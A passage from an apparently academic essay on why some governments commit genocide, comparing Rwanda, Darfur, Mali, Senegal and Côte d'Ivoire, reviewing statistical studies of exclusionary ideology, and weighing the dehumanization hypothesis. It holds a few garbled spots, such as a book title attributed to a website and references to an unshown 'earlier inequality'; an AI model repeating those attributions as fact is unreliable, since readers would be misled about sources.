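| Rwanda, 1990–1994 | The RPF neared the capital in 1993 and won the war in July 1994 | The Hutu revolution, which gave the state to the Hutu majority | The RPF and its Tutsi "accomplices" | 500,000 to 800,000 Tutsi killed |
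| Sudan (Darfur), from 2003 | Rebels raided garrisons but never threatened the capital | Arab-Islamic nationalism | Bandits and outlaws | Militias and the army destroyed villages; perhaps 300,000 deaths, most from hunger and disease |

Houphouët-Boigny, Côte d'Ivoire's president until 1993, encouraged farmers from poorer neighboring countries to settle in the cocoa belt. By 1998 foreigners made up about a quarter of the population. Senghor, a Catholic from a minority ethnic group, governed mostly Muslim Senegal for twenty years. Mali's government signed a pact with the Tuareg rebels in 1992, took many of them into the army, and in 1996 burned some 3,000 surrendered weapons at a ceremony in Timbuktu.

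In Rwanda, Hutu politicians overthrew the Tutsi monarchy and won independence from Belgium between 1959 and 1962. Their successors told a different kind of story, in which this was the moment the country's rightful owners took it back. Sudan's rulers, most of them from the Nile valley, defined the nation as Arab and Muslim. The rebels in Darfur drew most of their support from the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa, who are Muslim but not Arab.

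### A movement or a population

When rebels come mainly from one ethnic group, a government has to decide whether it is fighting the rebels or the whole group. In Straus's theory, that decision depends largely on the country's founding narrative. If, in that narrative, the state belongs to everyone, the rebels are citizens who have broken away, and the government can still offer them posts, money or autonomy. If the state belongs to one group, the rebellion looks like an attack by outsiders, and leaders more easily believe that the rebels' entire ethnic group is behind it and that no concession will satisfy them.

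In the earlier inequality, a plural narrative raises r_a, the share of the danger that leaders expect a settlement to remove. It probably also raises c_k, because killing people whom the state claims to serve undermines that claim. Neither effect requires leaders to like the rebels' ethnic group.

Narratives also influence what happens below the national leadership. Straus argues that genocide needs an alliance between national leaders, who authorize and coordinate the violence, and local people, who identify the victims and often kill them. Mali had ethnic hatred and local men willing to kill. In 1994 a militia called Ganda Koy, with help from some soldiers, began killing Tuareg and Arab civilians, and its pamphlets described the nomads as foreigners who should be driven out. But President Alpha Oumar Konaré's government chose to keep negotiating with the rebels, and the militia never gained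 a national sponsor.

Rwanda's leaders seem to have decided to exterminate the Tutsi over days rather than years. Sangam's *War, Leadership, and Genocide in Modern Africa*, a Sri Lankan Tamil website's review of Straus's book, endorses his argument that the hard-liners first concentrated on the RPF when the war resumed in April 1994, and that the plan to wipe out the Tutsi took shape over the following days. On this reading, military danger turned the revolution's story into a reason to kill all Tutsi. The story had not made genocide inevitable, since Hutu leaders had already been telling it for thirty years.

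The Fletcher Forum's *How Mass Atrocities End* takes the opposite view, that Rwanda's regime pursued the killing for its own sake, because the regime diverted military resources from the war against the RPF to killing Tutsi. This would be a strange choice if the leaders wanted only to stop the rebel army, but it would make sense if they thought Tutsi civilians were part of that army. The diversion is therefore clearer evidence of how far they had expanded their idea of the enemy than of a lack of any security motive.

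Events still influence when the killing begins. In *Triggers of Mass Atrocities*, Straus (2015) found that, in a nonrandom set of atrocities mostly since the Second World War, battlefield changes, assassinations and seizures of territory were the events most consistently followed by a surge in killing. He counts this in favor of strategic theories. But the missile that killed Rwanda's president in April 1994 also killed Burundi's president, another Hutu on the same plane. Genocide followed in Rwanda, but the Burundian president's death set off little violence in his own country.

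Straus attributes the contrast between Rwanda and Burundi to each country's political situation and to the Rwandan president being the main target when the plane carrying both presidents was shot down. Tutsi also led Burundi's army, so Hutu extremists there could not have used it against the Tutsi population.

### Whether the threats were comparable

Two of the three governments that held back, those of Mali and Senegal, faced much less danger than Rwanda's. In February 1993 the RPF came within about 30 kilometers of Kigali, Rwanda's capital. Tuareg rebels could not have taken Bamako in the 1990s, nor could the Casamance separatists have taken Dakar. A strategic theorist can argue that Mali and Senegal avoided genocide because their leaders were never frightened enough to consider it.

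Darfur is hard to reconcile with that answer because, as Sangam points out, the rebels there never endangered the government in Khartoum either. Mali and Darfur are probably the best-matched pair in the book, because both rebellions began in remote regions and divided people along lines they described as racial. Mali's government negotiated, while Sudan's armed militias against whole villages. Straus argues that Sudan's leaders saw any challenge to the state's Arab-Islamic identity as grave. This may well be right, but it means that the narrative about the state's identity partly determined how serious the threat seemed, as well as how the government responded, so threat and narrative are no longer separate causes.

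Sudan's rulers also had strategic reasons that Mali's lacked. They had been fighting rebels in the south for twenty years, and concessions to Darfur might have encouraged other regions to revolt. Many of their soldiers came from Darfur and were unreliable there, so the government turned to militias, many of whose members wanted land. Mali had just replaced a military dictatorship with an elected government that wanted to distance itself from the old regime's repression.

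Sudan's peace with the south fits poorly with Straus's argument. In January 2005, the Sudanese leaders who were waging the Darfur campaign signed an agreement that gave southern rebels a share of power and southerners a vote on independence. Most southerners were neither Arab nor Muslim, so they fitted the founding narrative even less well than the people of Darfur did. The government negotiated after failing to defeat the rebels in a war that killed perhaps two million people. Evidently, leaders can make a deal with a group their narrative excludes when they have no better option.

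Some people also dispute that Darfur was a genocide. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2005 that the government had no genocidal policy, and that those who organized the attacks mainly wanted to drive villagers from their homes as part of a counterinsurgency. The International Criminal Court later charged President Omar al-Bashir with genocide. Straus defines genocide as sustained, large-scale violence against a selected group by perpetrators who aim to destroy it. If the commission was right about the aim, Darfur was not a genocide by that definition, and Rwanda is the only one among his five cases.

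Côte d'Ivoire's government faced a threat close to Rwanda's. President Laurent Gbagbo lost half his country in 2002, refused to accept defeat in the 2010 election, and lost the rest within two weeks in the spring of 2011. His forces and militias killed northerners and West African migrants whom they took for supporters of his rival, Alassane Ouattara. Ouattara's forces killed hundreds of people in the western town of Duékoué. But neither side tried to exterminate an ethnic group, even though Gbagbo stood to lose everything. Côte d'Ivoire is therefore stronger evidence than Mali or Senegal that a severe threat is not sufficient for genocide.

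### Money and foreign troops

France had about 4,000 soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire for much of the conflict, and several thousand UN peacekeepers joined them in 2004. The French and UN troops kept the armies apart, and in April 2011 their helicopters destroyed some of Gbagbo's heavy weapons. In Rwanda, by contrast, the UN withdrew most of its 2,500 peacekeepers two weeks into the genocide. Foreign troops could explain the difference between the two countries without reference to founding narratives.

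Peacekeepers cannot explain the restraint in Mali or Senegal, where none stood between the army and the minority. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* concludes that national political agendas, rather than international policy or interventions, determine how atrocities end. That finding fits Mali and Senegal, but it is only indirect evidence about why some leaders never start mass killing, because it concerns violence already under way.

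Straus also gives some weight to economics. Leaders have a reason for restraint if mass killing would ruin the economy or the state's revenue, and Côte d'Ivoire, the world's largest cocoa producer, relied heavily on the migrants its nationalists resented. This economic reason is hard to separate from the founding narrative, because Houphouët-Boigny welcomed migrants partly for their labor. But economic dependence did not prevent genocide in Rwanda, where the government relied on coffee exports and foreign aid and the killing endangered both.

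A government must also control people before it can kill them systematically. Gbagbo did not hold the north, where many of his supposed enemies lived, though millions of northerners and migrants lived within his reach in the south. Some restraint also came from residents rather than from the president or foreigners. *The Dynamics of Restraint in Côte d'Ivoire* (Allouche and Zadi Zadi, 2013) examines "islands of peace", where residents contained violence while it spread elsewhere, and looks for both local and structural reasons. If such places were common, national speeches explain only part of the restraint.

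Comparing five countries cannot isolate the effect of any one cause when there are at least five possible causes (narrative, threat, economic interest, foreign troops and control of territory). Simon Turner, reviewing Straus's book in 2018, notes that Straus claims only to be building a theory. Confirming that theory would require other cases, because Straus developed it from these.

### Recognizing a founding narrative in advance

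Houphouët-Boigny had been dead for nine years when Côte d'Ivoire's civil war began. His successor, Henri Konan Bédié, had promoted *ivoirité*, a doctrine of authentic Ivorian identity that cast doubt on the citizenship of northerners and the children of migrants. Politicians used it to keep Ouattara out of two presidential elections. Straus argues that the older, inclusive narrative still restrained people. But if there had been a genocide, a historian could easily have named *ivoirité* as the ideology behind it.

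Rwanda's record was mixed too. President Habyarimana took power in 1973 promising peace and national unity, and his government suppressed open talk of ethnic conflict but kept ethnic quotas and identity cards. An analyst reading his speeches in 1985 might have underestimated the danger. The reviewer on Sangam, who otherwise admires the book, was also unsure how anyone would identify a founding narrative before the crisis it is supposed to influence.

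The speech database helps because anyone can check how often presidents spoke of one people or of many, but it has no rule for which president's speeches count when they conflict. A stricter test would have raters who do not know the outcome classify each country from its speeches alone, then compare their ratings with what happened. Straus's interviews are weaker evidence. Turner objects that Straus treats what members of the elite told him as fact, even though Straus acknowledges the problem. Politicians in countries that avoided genocide have an interest in crediting their own tolerance.

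Straus made one checkable forecast, in early 2016, when he said that Myanmar looked more at risk of genocide than the Central African Republic, and Sudan or South Sudan more than Congo. Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya the next year, and mass ethnic killing returned to Darfur in 2023. But he had reasoned that large-scale coordinated killing needs a working state, so the forecast mostly tested his views on state capacity. In Sudan the killing came as the state collapsed, a situation he had thought less dangerous.

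### Later wars in Mali, Sudan and Ethiopia

Mali's tradition of dialogue did not protect its civilians for long. Jihadist groups took over much of the north in 2012 and spread to the center, where they recruited many Fulani herders. In March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters, widely identified as Russian mercenaries, killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura, according to the UN human rights office. They picked out men with signs of jihadist allegiance, such as long beards and ankle-length trousers. This was mass murder on flimsy evidence, but the soldiers were still looking for members of a movement. Fulani had more to fear from ethnic militias, which killed about 160 people, including children, in the village of Ogossagou in 2019. Military rulers seized power in 2020 and formally ended the peace agreement with Tuareg rebels in January 2024, so a narrative of dialogue can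 apparently lose its influence within a generation.

In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have carried out the worst ethnic killing since 2023. The RSF is a paramilitary that grew out of the Darfur militias and is now at war with the army. UN experts reported an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 deaths in the city of El Geneina in 2023, where the RSF and allied Arab militias hunted Masalit people. The continuity with 2003 supports Straus, but his measure would not have shown the danger, because it relies on official language, which is a poor guide to an armed group seeking foreign recognition. In February 2025 the RSF signed a charter promising a secular, democratic state for all Sudanese. That October its fighters captured El Fasher and killed large numbers of civilians, many of them Zaghawa.

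Ethiopia may be the most instructive of the three cases. Its 1995 constitution is highly pluralist, placing sovereignty in the country's "nations, nationalities and peoples" and giving them the right to secede. From 2020 to 2022 the government fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which ruled the northern region of Tigray. Researchers at Ghent University estimate that hundreds of thousands of civilians died, many from hunger and lack of medical care, though their figures are rough. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had used starvation as a method of warfare.

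Ethiopian Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed called the TPLF a cancer and a weed, but insisted that his enemy was the party and not the Tigrayan people. When Tigrayan forces came within about 200 kilometers of the capital in November 2021, police detained thousands of Tigrayans there but did not massacre them. Like the Allied blockade of Germany, the government's siege eased after the two sides signed a peace agreement, which they did a year later.

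In Western Tigray, by contrast, forces from the neighboring Amhara region claimed the area as their own and drove out several hundred thousand Tigrayans. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called this ethnic cleansing. The Amhara authorities wanted the land without the people on it, a motive that fits Downes's theory. Whether Ethiopia fits Straus's theory depends on whether one treats the 1995 constitution or the Amhara nationalists' older claim to the land as the founding narrative.

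## Statistical tests of exclusionary ideology as a cause of genocide

Statistical studies cover many more crises than Straus's five-country comparison, but they usually have to reduce a government's beliefs to a yes-or-no variable. Most build on a study by Harff that the CIA commissioned in 1998 as part of a Clinton administration effort to detect genocide earlier.

### Harff's six risk factors

Harff began with 126 state failures, meaning internal wars and regime collapses, that started between 1955 and 1997. Geno-/politicide followed in 35 of them, and she looked for how those differed from the other 91. Because all the governments in her sample were already in serious trouble, she was comparing the two cells in the top row of the earlier two-by-two table, where leaders face a threat and either do or do not hold an exclusionary ideology.

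The six factors that raised the risk were a record of political upheaval, an earlier geno-/politicide, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade, and an exclusionary ideology among the leaders. Her model with all six correctly classified 26 of the 35 geno-/politicides (74%) and 66 of the 91 other crises (73%). Always predicting "no geno-/politicide" would have been right 72% of the time but would have missed all 35 cases. About half of the model's warnings were false alarms.

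Exclusionary ideology had an odds ratio of 2.55 in Harff's model. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A country in crisis with none of the model's six risk factors has a 2.8% chance of geno-/politicide, which is odds of about 0.029. Multiplying the odds by 2.55 gives 0.073, or a chance of about 7%, and Harff's table lists 0.069. Her text describes such figures as the amount by which a factor "increased" the probability, which would make the total 9.7%, but only a total of 6.9% fits the odds ratio.

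An exclusionary ideology therefore more than doubles a small risk, though the estimate is imprecise. Its p-value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval implied by Harff's figures runs from roughly 0.9 to 7, so the true effect could be nil or very large. Harff argues that including every case rules out sampling error, but chance still affects which crises end in genocide, and a few different outcomes among the 35 could have changed the result noticeably.

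The model gives a 79% risk to a country that has the other five factors but no exclusionary ideology, and a 90% risk to one that has all six. Harff placed Rwanda and Burundi in the group without the ideology in 2001, when Tutsi minorities dominated both governments. The 79% is calculated from the model rather than counted from cases, so it does not by itself show that genocide can happen without such an ideology. The odds ratio of 2.55 is better evidence, because it would have been infinite if all 35 geno-/politicides had occurred under leaders with exclusionary ideologies. Some of them therefore began in countries where Harff recorded no such ideology the year before.

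Sri Lanka is a likely example. By mid-1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement of Sinhalese rebels, was close to defeating the Sinhalese-dominated government and had rejected negotiations. The government let the military act as it saw fit, and death squads killed 13,000 to 30,000 people, many of them young Sinhalese in poor rural areas. Harff calls the government desperate and mentions no exclusionary doctrine, and her list of risks for 2001 records none in Sri Lanka. She classes the episode as retributive, meaning a government tried to destroy its opponents' base of support, rather than ideological, where a new elite wants to purify society.

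The killing in Sri Lanka stopped in January 1990, after the security forces had eliminated the JVP's leaders and terrorized its supporters. The case is good evidence that a security motive can lead to politicide, even against people of the government's own ethnic group, but it is weak evidence about extermination, because the killers stopped when the threat was gone. Harff's category covers both kinds of killing, so her model cannot show whether ideology matters more for one than for the other.

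### What Harff counted as an exclusionary ideology

The regimes Harff coded as exclusionary included strict Marxist-Leninist states, Islamic states that allowed little expression of other religions, and governments with doctrines of ethnic superiority, such as apartheid South Africa. She also included secular nationalists who barred religious movements from politics, as in Turkey and Egypt, and rigidly anticommunist governments, among them the military "national security" regimes of Latin America in the 1960s and 1970s.

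The anticommunist regimes make it hard to use Harff's result against the strategic account. National security doctrines, such as Guatemala's doctrine of the "internal enemy," taught officers that the main danger to the state came from subversives at home. When officers who believed this killed suspected leftists, Harff coded their belief as an exclusionary ideology, but it was also a belief about security. Leader Maynard would not see this as a problem, since he thinks such doctrines are ideological. But a variable that partly measures security doctrine cannot show that ideology adds anything to security motives.

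Her coding may also understate the effect of the most dangerous ideologies. Turkey and Egypt excluded some movements from politics, which is very different from believing that a group must disappear. Putting mild and extreme doctrines in the same category should weaken the measured link with genocide. The published figures don't show which problem is larger. Re-estimating the model without the anticommunist regimes would be a simple first test.

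Harff based her coding on standard political handbooks, and an independent team repeated it. But coders who know that a regime committed genocide may be more likely to classify its ideology as exclusionary. The list of genocides has a related weakness because Harff used hate propaganda as one sign of genocidal intent.

Harff also took her data from the year before each geno-/politicide began. The killing in Chile began in September 1973, so her data for Chile describe the elected government of Salvador Allende, whose supporters became the victims. She notes that this made Chile look like a democracy in her model. The ideology variable would also have described Allende's government rather than General Pinochet's.

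### Hazlett's correction

A more general problem with timing led to Hazlett's 2011 reanalysis, *New Lessons Learned?*, which pointed out that Harff had used data from different points in the two groups of crises. For crises that led to genocide, she used data from the year before the killing, which could be long after the crisis began. For the others, she used data from between one year before the crisis began and three years after. No forecaster could do this in real time, because it requires knowing when a genocide will begin.

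Hazlett instead used the year before the crisis began in every case. After he merged some duplicate entries, 124 crises remained. The coefficient for exclusionary ideology rose from 0.94 to 1.30, and its p-value fell to 0.022. An earlier genocide and a minority elite no longer predicted genocide.

This is close to a test that the debate needs, because it measures ideology before the crisis. The result makes it less likely that governments merely adopt exclusionary ideologies during a war to excuse killing. The disadvantage is that a government can fall during a long crisis. If Cambodia's crisis began with the civil war of 1970, for example, the corrected data describe the government of 1969 rather than the Khmer Rouge, who took power in 1975.

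Hazlett then built a model he called strategic, which treats genocide as a tool that some regimes use against serious challengers. He added predictors such as whether the crisis began with a war, the strength of the state and, in a second version, the size of the army and the limits on the leader's power. He also modeled the risk in each year of a crisis. Exclusionary ideology remained a significant predictor in all of these models. The odds multipliers below are calculated from the coefficients.

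| Model | Observations | Ideology coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harff's original | 126 crises | 0.94 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| Hazlett, corrected timing | 124 crises | 1.30 | 3.7 | 0.022 |
| Hazlett, first strategic model | 124 crises | 2.88 | 18 | 0.001 |
| Hazlett, second strategic model | 124 crises | 4.01 | 55 | 0.001 |
| Hazlett, year by year | 1,041 crisis years | 0.96 | 2.6 | 0.034 |

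The estimate that an exclusionary ideology multiplies the odds of genocide by 55 is hard to believe. The second strategic model estimates nine effects from only about 33 genocides, or fewer than four per effect, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. With so few cases, the model may be overfitted. Some combination of the nine variables may separate the genocides from the other crises almost perfectly by luck, in which case logistic regression produces enormous coefficients.

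Other estimates in the same model also look wrong. In that model, autocracy multiplies the odds of genocide by about 750 compared with democracy. Strong limits on a leader's power multiply the odds by about 170 in countries with small armies, though Hazlett expected such limits to reduce the risk.

Hazlett tested the model on crises that he had not used to fit it. He added 18 more recent crises to the original 124, then repeatedly set aside 18 at random and fitted the model to the rest, 500 times in all. The share of crises classified correctly fell only slightly, from 85% to 83%, but none of the 18 recent crises had led to genocide, which made the combined set somewhat easier to classify. The share of genocides classified correctly fell further, from 91% to 76%. Hazlett had also chosen the variables using most of the same crises. The model may still be useful for forecasting, but 55 is not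 a reliable estimate of the size of ideology's effect.

The most credible estimates of the multiplier, from about 2.6 to 3.7, probably come from the corrected version of Harff's model and the yearly model. In the yearly model, an exclusionary ideology raises the chance that genocide will begin in the next year of a crisis from 0.8% to 2.1%. That is a substantial increase, but genocide would still not begin in nearly 98 out of 100 such years.

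Hazlett warns against reading any of his results as proof of causes. He also left out whether rebels fought as guerrillas, because a forecaster often cannot know this when a crisis begins. Guerrilla warfare matters a great deal in Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay's study, so if governments with exclusionary ideologies happened to face more guerrilla wars, some of the effect Hazlett attributes to ideology would be due to the type of war. But ideology remained a predictor even in models that he designed to emphasize strategic motives.

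### Whether ideology changes the effect of a threat

Harff's and Hazlett's models include ideology as one risk factor among several. In the ideological account, though, a threat leads to extermination only in combination with ideology. Testing this requires an interaction term, which lets the effect of a threat differ between leaders with an exclusionary ideology and leaders without one.

*How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?* (Hong and Kim, 2019) tests the role of exclusionary ideology using data from 1955 to 2010. It examines countries with territorial rivalries or claims involving other states, because leaders in these disputes may suspect a group at home of helping the foreign enemy. Territorial threats raised the risk of geno-/politicide onset only when leaders held exclusionary ideologies. The result held after controlling for civil and interstate wars, and in a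 sample limited to countries in acute upheaval. There was little evidence that the effect of other foreign threats depended on ideology in this way.

This is the most direct statistical support for the ideological account, but few genocides began in those years, so Hong and Kim could easily have missed a real but modest effect of territorial threats under other leaders. They also count a state's own ambitions to expand as part of its territorial environment. A nationalist leader may claim a neighbor's land because of the same ideology that makes him hostile to a minority at home, in which case the ideology helped to create the threat.

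Uzonyi argued in 2018 that rivalry between states makes mass killing more likely, without requiring any particular ideology. Hong and Kim object that he studied every year in which killing was under way rather than the year in which it began. A campaign that lasts ten years then counts ten times, and the results mix the causes of its start with the causes of its length. Both findings could still be correct. If rivalry greatly raised the risk under exclusionary leaders and had no effect under others, a study that combined all leaders would still find that rivalry raised the risk on average.

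A later test gives less support to the interaction. In a master's thesis at McGill University, *The Strategic Versus the Neo-Ideological Model*, Palcu-Johnston (2023) used data on 158 countries from 1955 to 2011. He expected threats to be more dangerous when leaders held exclusionary beliefs, but found no such interaction for the threats he studied, which included wars, coups and assassinations. Exclusionary beliefs were still strongly associated with mass killing, but guerrilla war was not, contrary to Valentino's theory.

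These results conflict less with Hong and Kim's than they seem to, because Hong and Kim found the interaction only for territorial disputes between states. Even without an interaction, ideology can add more to the risk of genocide in a threatened country than in a calm one. Suppose that a threat triples the odds of genocide, that ideology multiplies them by 2.55, and that the two do not interact. If the yearly risk is 0.5% with neither, ideology alone raises it to about 1.3%, a threat alone to 1.5%, and both together to 3.7%. Ideology then adds 0.8 percentage points in a calm country and 2.2 in a threatened one.

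Palcu-Johnston's finding counts against the idea that exclusionary beliefs lead to genocide mainly by changing how leaders interpret wars and coups. The beliefs may instead make leaders willing to kill for other reasons, such as a wish to remake society.

### Revolutionaries with and without exclusionary ideologies

Revolutionaries are useful to study because they often face serious opposition but differ in their beliefs. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, examined 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Revolutionary leaders were in power for 13% of the country-years but began 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides. They began about two per 100 years in power, compared with 0.8 for leaders who took power through coups and other irregular means and 0.3 for those who took office by normal procedures.

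About half of the revolutionary leaders held exclusionary ideologies by Harff's criteria. After accounting for wars, instability and other factors, Kim found that the odds of starting a geno-/politicide were about 7.5 times as high for these exclusionary leaders as for leaders who took office normally. For other revolutionaries, the odds were 1.8 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups of revolutionaries was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Revolution and the experience of seizing power do not seem to be enough to explain these killings.

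But leaders who fought their way to power may also be more likely to hold exclusionary ideologies. Kim found a significantly higher risk for violent revolutionaries but not for peaceful ones, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. He tested violence and ideology in separate models, so some of the apparent effect of ideology could come from a leader's experience of using violence successfully. Kim acknowledges that he cannot determine from his results how much each contributes.

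Kim found that revolutionary leaders still posed a raised risk of mass killing after ten to twenty-five years in power, not only in the first few years after a revolution, when leaders are least secure. Kim also found no evidence that their tendency to commit mass killing depended on being at war. These findings are hard to reconcile with a purely strategic account, unless these leaders still felt threatened in ways that data on wars do not capture.

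### A route to genocide without an exclusionary ideology

Regression estimates the average effect of each factor, so it can miss a cause that matters only in certain combinations. Williams (2016), in *More Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, compared 139 cases of genocide and non-genocide using qualitative comparative analysis. This method sorts cases by the conditions present to find which combinations reliably lead to the outcome.

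According to the summary in *Why Genocide Occurs*, two conditions had to come together: an autocratic regime, and an elite whose ethnicity was politically salient. Genocide followed when either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval was also present. In symbols, the finding is:

autocracy AND salient elite ethnicity AND (exclusionary ideology OR upheaval) → genocide

Upheaval can therefore take the place of an exclusionary ideology, which is evidence that such an ideology is not necessary for genocide. But threat alone is still not enough, because the ethnic identity of the country's rulers must also have become a political issue. Leaders in such a country may already suspect whole groups of disloyalty without any official doctrine about them. Whether that suspicion counts as ideology depends again on how broadly one defines the word.

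Regression and this method also give different results on ethnicity. Harff found that the political salience of the elite's ethnicity had no significant effect, and only a minority elite raised the risk in her model. Salience could matter in autocracies under severe strain but have little effect on average. Some combinations of conditions may also fit the 139 cases by chance, since this method is vulnerable to a kind of overfitting too.

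### Data that separate destruction from intimidation

Most of these studies use Harff's list of genocides or a later version of it, so their agreement about ideology is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. An alternative is the Targeted Mass Killing data set, which Charles Butcher and colleagues introduced in 2020. It now covers 1946 to 2022 and contains about 200 episodes, several times as many as Harff's list. More cases would reduce the overfitting that makes Hazlett's largest coefficients hard to trust.

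The new data also record the killers' intent for each year. The definition covers both attempts to destroy a group and killing that intimidates a group by making its members fear for its survival. These two categories roughly match extermination and coercive killing. If the ideological account is right, exclusionary ideology should predict attempts at destruction much better than it predicts intimidation. If a purely strategic account is right, ideology should do little to help predict either once the threat is known.

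Chesler and Verdeja's 2025 study of triggers does not settle whether exclusionary ideology causes genocide, because it tested events such as lost battles and coups rather than beliefs. A better test would combine the newer data on intent with a measure of what leaders believed before each crisis. Harff's yes-or-no coding would be a poor measure because it puts a doctrine of national security in the same category as a belief that an ethnic group has no right to exist.

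## Whether killers must see their victims as less than human

Nazi propagandists compared Jews to rats and lice, and Hutu propagandists called Tutsi snakes and cockroaches. Many scholars think such comparisons help cause killing. According to the dehumanization hypothesis, most people are strongly inhibited from killing other human beings, and killers overcome this inhibition by seeing their victims as less than human. If this is right, a leader who kills only out of fear still needs followers who see the victims that way, so a security motive alone is not enough.

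### How dehumanization might make killing easier

The psychologist Herbert Kelman set out the idea in 1973, in an article on violence without moral restraint. He was more interested in what weakens the restraints that usually stop people from killing than in why they want to kill. Albert Bandura later treated dehumanization as one of several ways people disengage their own moral standards, along with blaming the victim.

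The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, in *The Problem of Humanity and the Problem of Monstrosity*, defines dehumanization as the attitude of regarding others as subhuman creatures, by which he means a belief and not just an insult. According to the University of New England's *David Livingstone Smith publishes new views on dehumanization*, he first argued that people attribute the essence of a lesser creature to their victims in order to disable their inhibitions against harming them.

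Researchers also use "dehumanization" more loosely, for three things that need not occur together. One is comparing a group to animals, though someone who calls its members rats may mean only that they are disgusting. Another is denying their mental capacities, by thinking that they plan, love or feel pain less than other people do. The third is excluding them from moral concern, which means giving their deaths little or no weight, whatever one thinks of their minds. American nuclear planners did not need to doubt that Soviet civilians could think and suffer to plan to kill millions of them. Conversely, parents care devotedly for a baby without believing that it has complex thoughts.

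Excluding victims from moral concern bears directly on mass killing because it lowers c_k, the term in the earlier inequality for how much a leader wants to avoid killing. The dehumanization hypothesis adds to this explanation only if animal metaphors or the denial of mental capacities cause that exclusion.

### Insults that only fit human beings

The psychologist Harriet Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, doubts that perpetrators usually see their victims as nonhuman, and that seeing them this way would put the victims in danger. Groups often compare themselves to animals, including repulsive ones. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent themselves. Propagandists also mix animal insults with words that make sense only for people. In a 1939 work, the Nazi writer Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers,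 thieves and deceivers.

Over makes a similar complaint about laboratory research. Psychologists asked people which qualities distinguish humans from other species, and got answers such as civility and rationality. They then counted a group as dehumanized if people thought it had less of these qualities. Over predicts that if the psychologists had asked how humans differ from angels, the answers would have included greed, jealousy and spite. People tend to think their enemies have more of those qualities than they do themselves.

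She suggests that an animal insult is simply an efficient way to say several bad things at once. "Louse" implies that the members of a group are threatening, contaminating, low in status and all alike. The Rwandan case fits this well, because the Tutsi exiles who raided the country in the 1960s had been known as "cockroaches". A broadcaster who used the word in 1994 was calling Tutsi civilians enemy infiltrators as well as vermin.

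Other critics start from how perpetrators behave. The philosopher Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, and the psychologist Johannes Lang, who has studied violence in the Nazi camps, argue that humiliation and revenge make sense only if the perpetrator sees the victim as human. Someone who saw his victims as rats would have no reason to shame them, or to kill one in public as a warning to the rest. Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in California in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. He was enraged because he knew women could choose their partners and had not chosen him.

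In their 2014 book *Virtuous Violence*, Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue that people often hurt and kill because they feel morally obliged to, as when a man kills his sister to restore the family's honor. Such a killer has no moral inhibition to overcome by dehumanizing his victim, because he believes that killing her is right.

These arguments show that many killers know their victims are human. They are strongest for killers who want their victims to suffer, and much weaker for a bomber crew or planning staff with no wish to humiliate anyone.

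### What the defenders concede

Smith accepted part of this criticism and revised his theory in 2016. He now argues that dehumanizers see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time, which makes the victims seem uncanny and monstrous. This would explain how Esser could call the same people worms and swindlers. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2020), Over asks what evidence could count against the new version, since describing victims as humans and describing them as animals both now support it. She also points out that cartoon animals mix human and animal traits but don't horrify people.

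Smith replies that we should often believe perpetrators and victims who say that dehumanization took place. Some perpetrators of mass violence have told interviewers that they did not see their victims as human. This testimony deserves some weight, but they gave it after the killing, when they had strong reasons to want it to be true.

Psychologists who work on dehumanization defend the concept differently. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) say that Over attacks a straw man, because they claim only that people see a dehumanized group as less human by degree, not that they believe its members literally belong to another species. They add that dehumanization is more than dislike, since measures of the two correlate only moderately and each predicts things that the other does not. They also argue that a few exceptions, such as pets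 that are loved though not human, do not refute a theory about averages.

This is a fair defense of the psychology, but it gives up much of what made the hypothesis interesting for the study of genocide. Vaes and colleagues say that most of the research does not concern harm, and that the studies that do rarely claim to show causes. If dehumanization means rating a group slightly lower on refinement or warmth, it is common in peaceful societies and cannot explain much about extermination by itself. The ratings are also ambiguous. *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, which defends the concept, notes that people would attribute fewer of these human traits to children than to adults, for reasons unrelated to denying children's humanity.

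### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) investigated when dehumanization contributes to violence. They call violence instrumental when people inflict it as a means to something else, without any particular wish to hurt the victims. Killing for security alone fits this definition. They call violence moral when the perpetrator thinks the victims deserve it.

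The experiments defined dehumanization only as the denial of mental capacities. Participants, all Americans recruited online, rated the victims' capacity to plan, feel pain, love and hate. In the first two experiments, a negative correlation (r) means that people who saw less humanity in the victims tended to approve more of harming them.

| Experiment | Participants | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
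|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of violent practices | 187 | Sweatshop labor and animal experiments: r = −0.39 | Executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers: r = −0.01 |
| Approval of drone strikes | 101 | Strikes that kill Iraqi civilians as a side effect: r = −0.34 | Strikes that kill ISIS terrorists: r = 0.11 |
| Willingness to break a man's thumb (1 to 7) | 363 | For $2 million: 4.64 if dehumanized, 3.90 if humanized | For recruiting poor women into prostitution: 4.04 if dehumanized, 4.13 if humanized |
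| Humanity seen in a stranger (1 to 5) | 352 | 3.91 after imagining pricking the stranger's finger for $10, 4.46 otherwise | 3.98 after imagining the pinprick as punishment, 3.78 otherwise |
| The same, with the stranger asleep | 362 | 2.99 after imagining the harm, 2.85 otherwise | 3.60 after imagining the harm, 2.98 otherwise |

The drone experiment is the closest to war. Participants saw ISIS terrorists as less human than Iraqi civilians, mainly because they thought the terrorists were less capable of love and compassion. But participants who saw the terrorists as least human were no more in favor of killing them. Nobody thought the Iraqi civilians deserved to die, and participants who saw the civilians as less human tended to support the strikes more.

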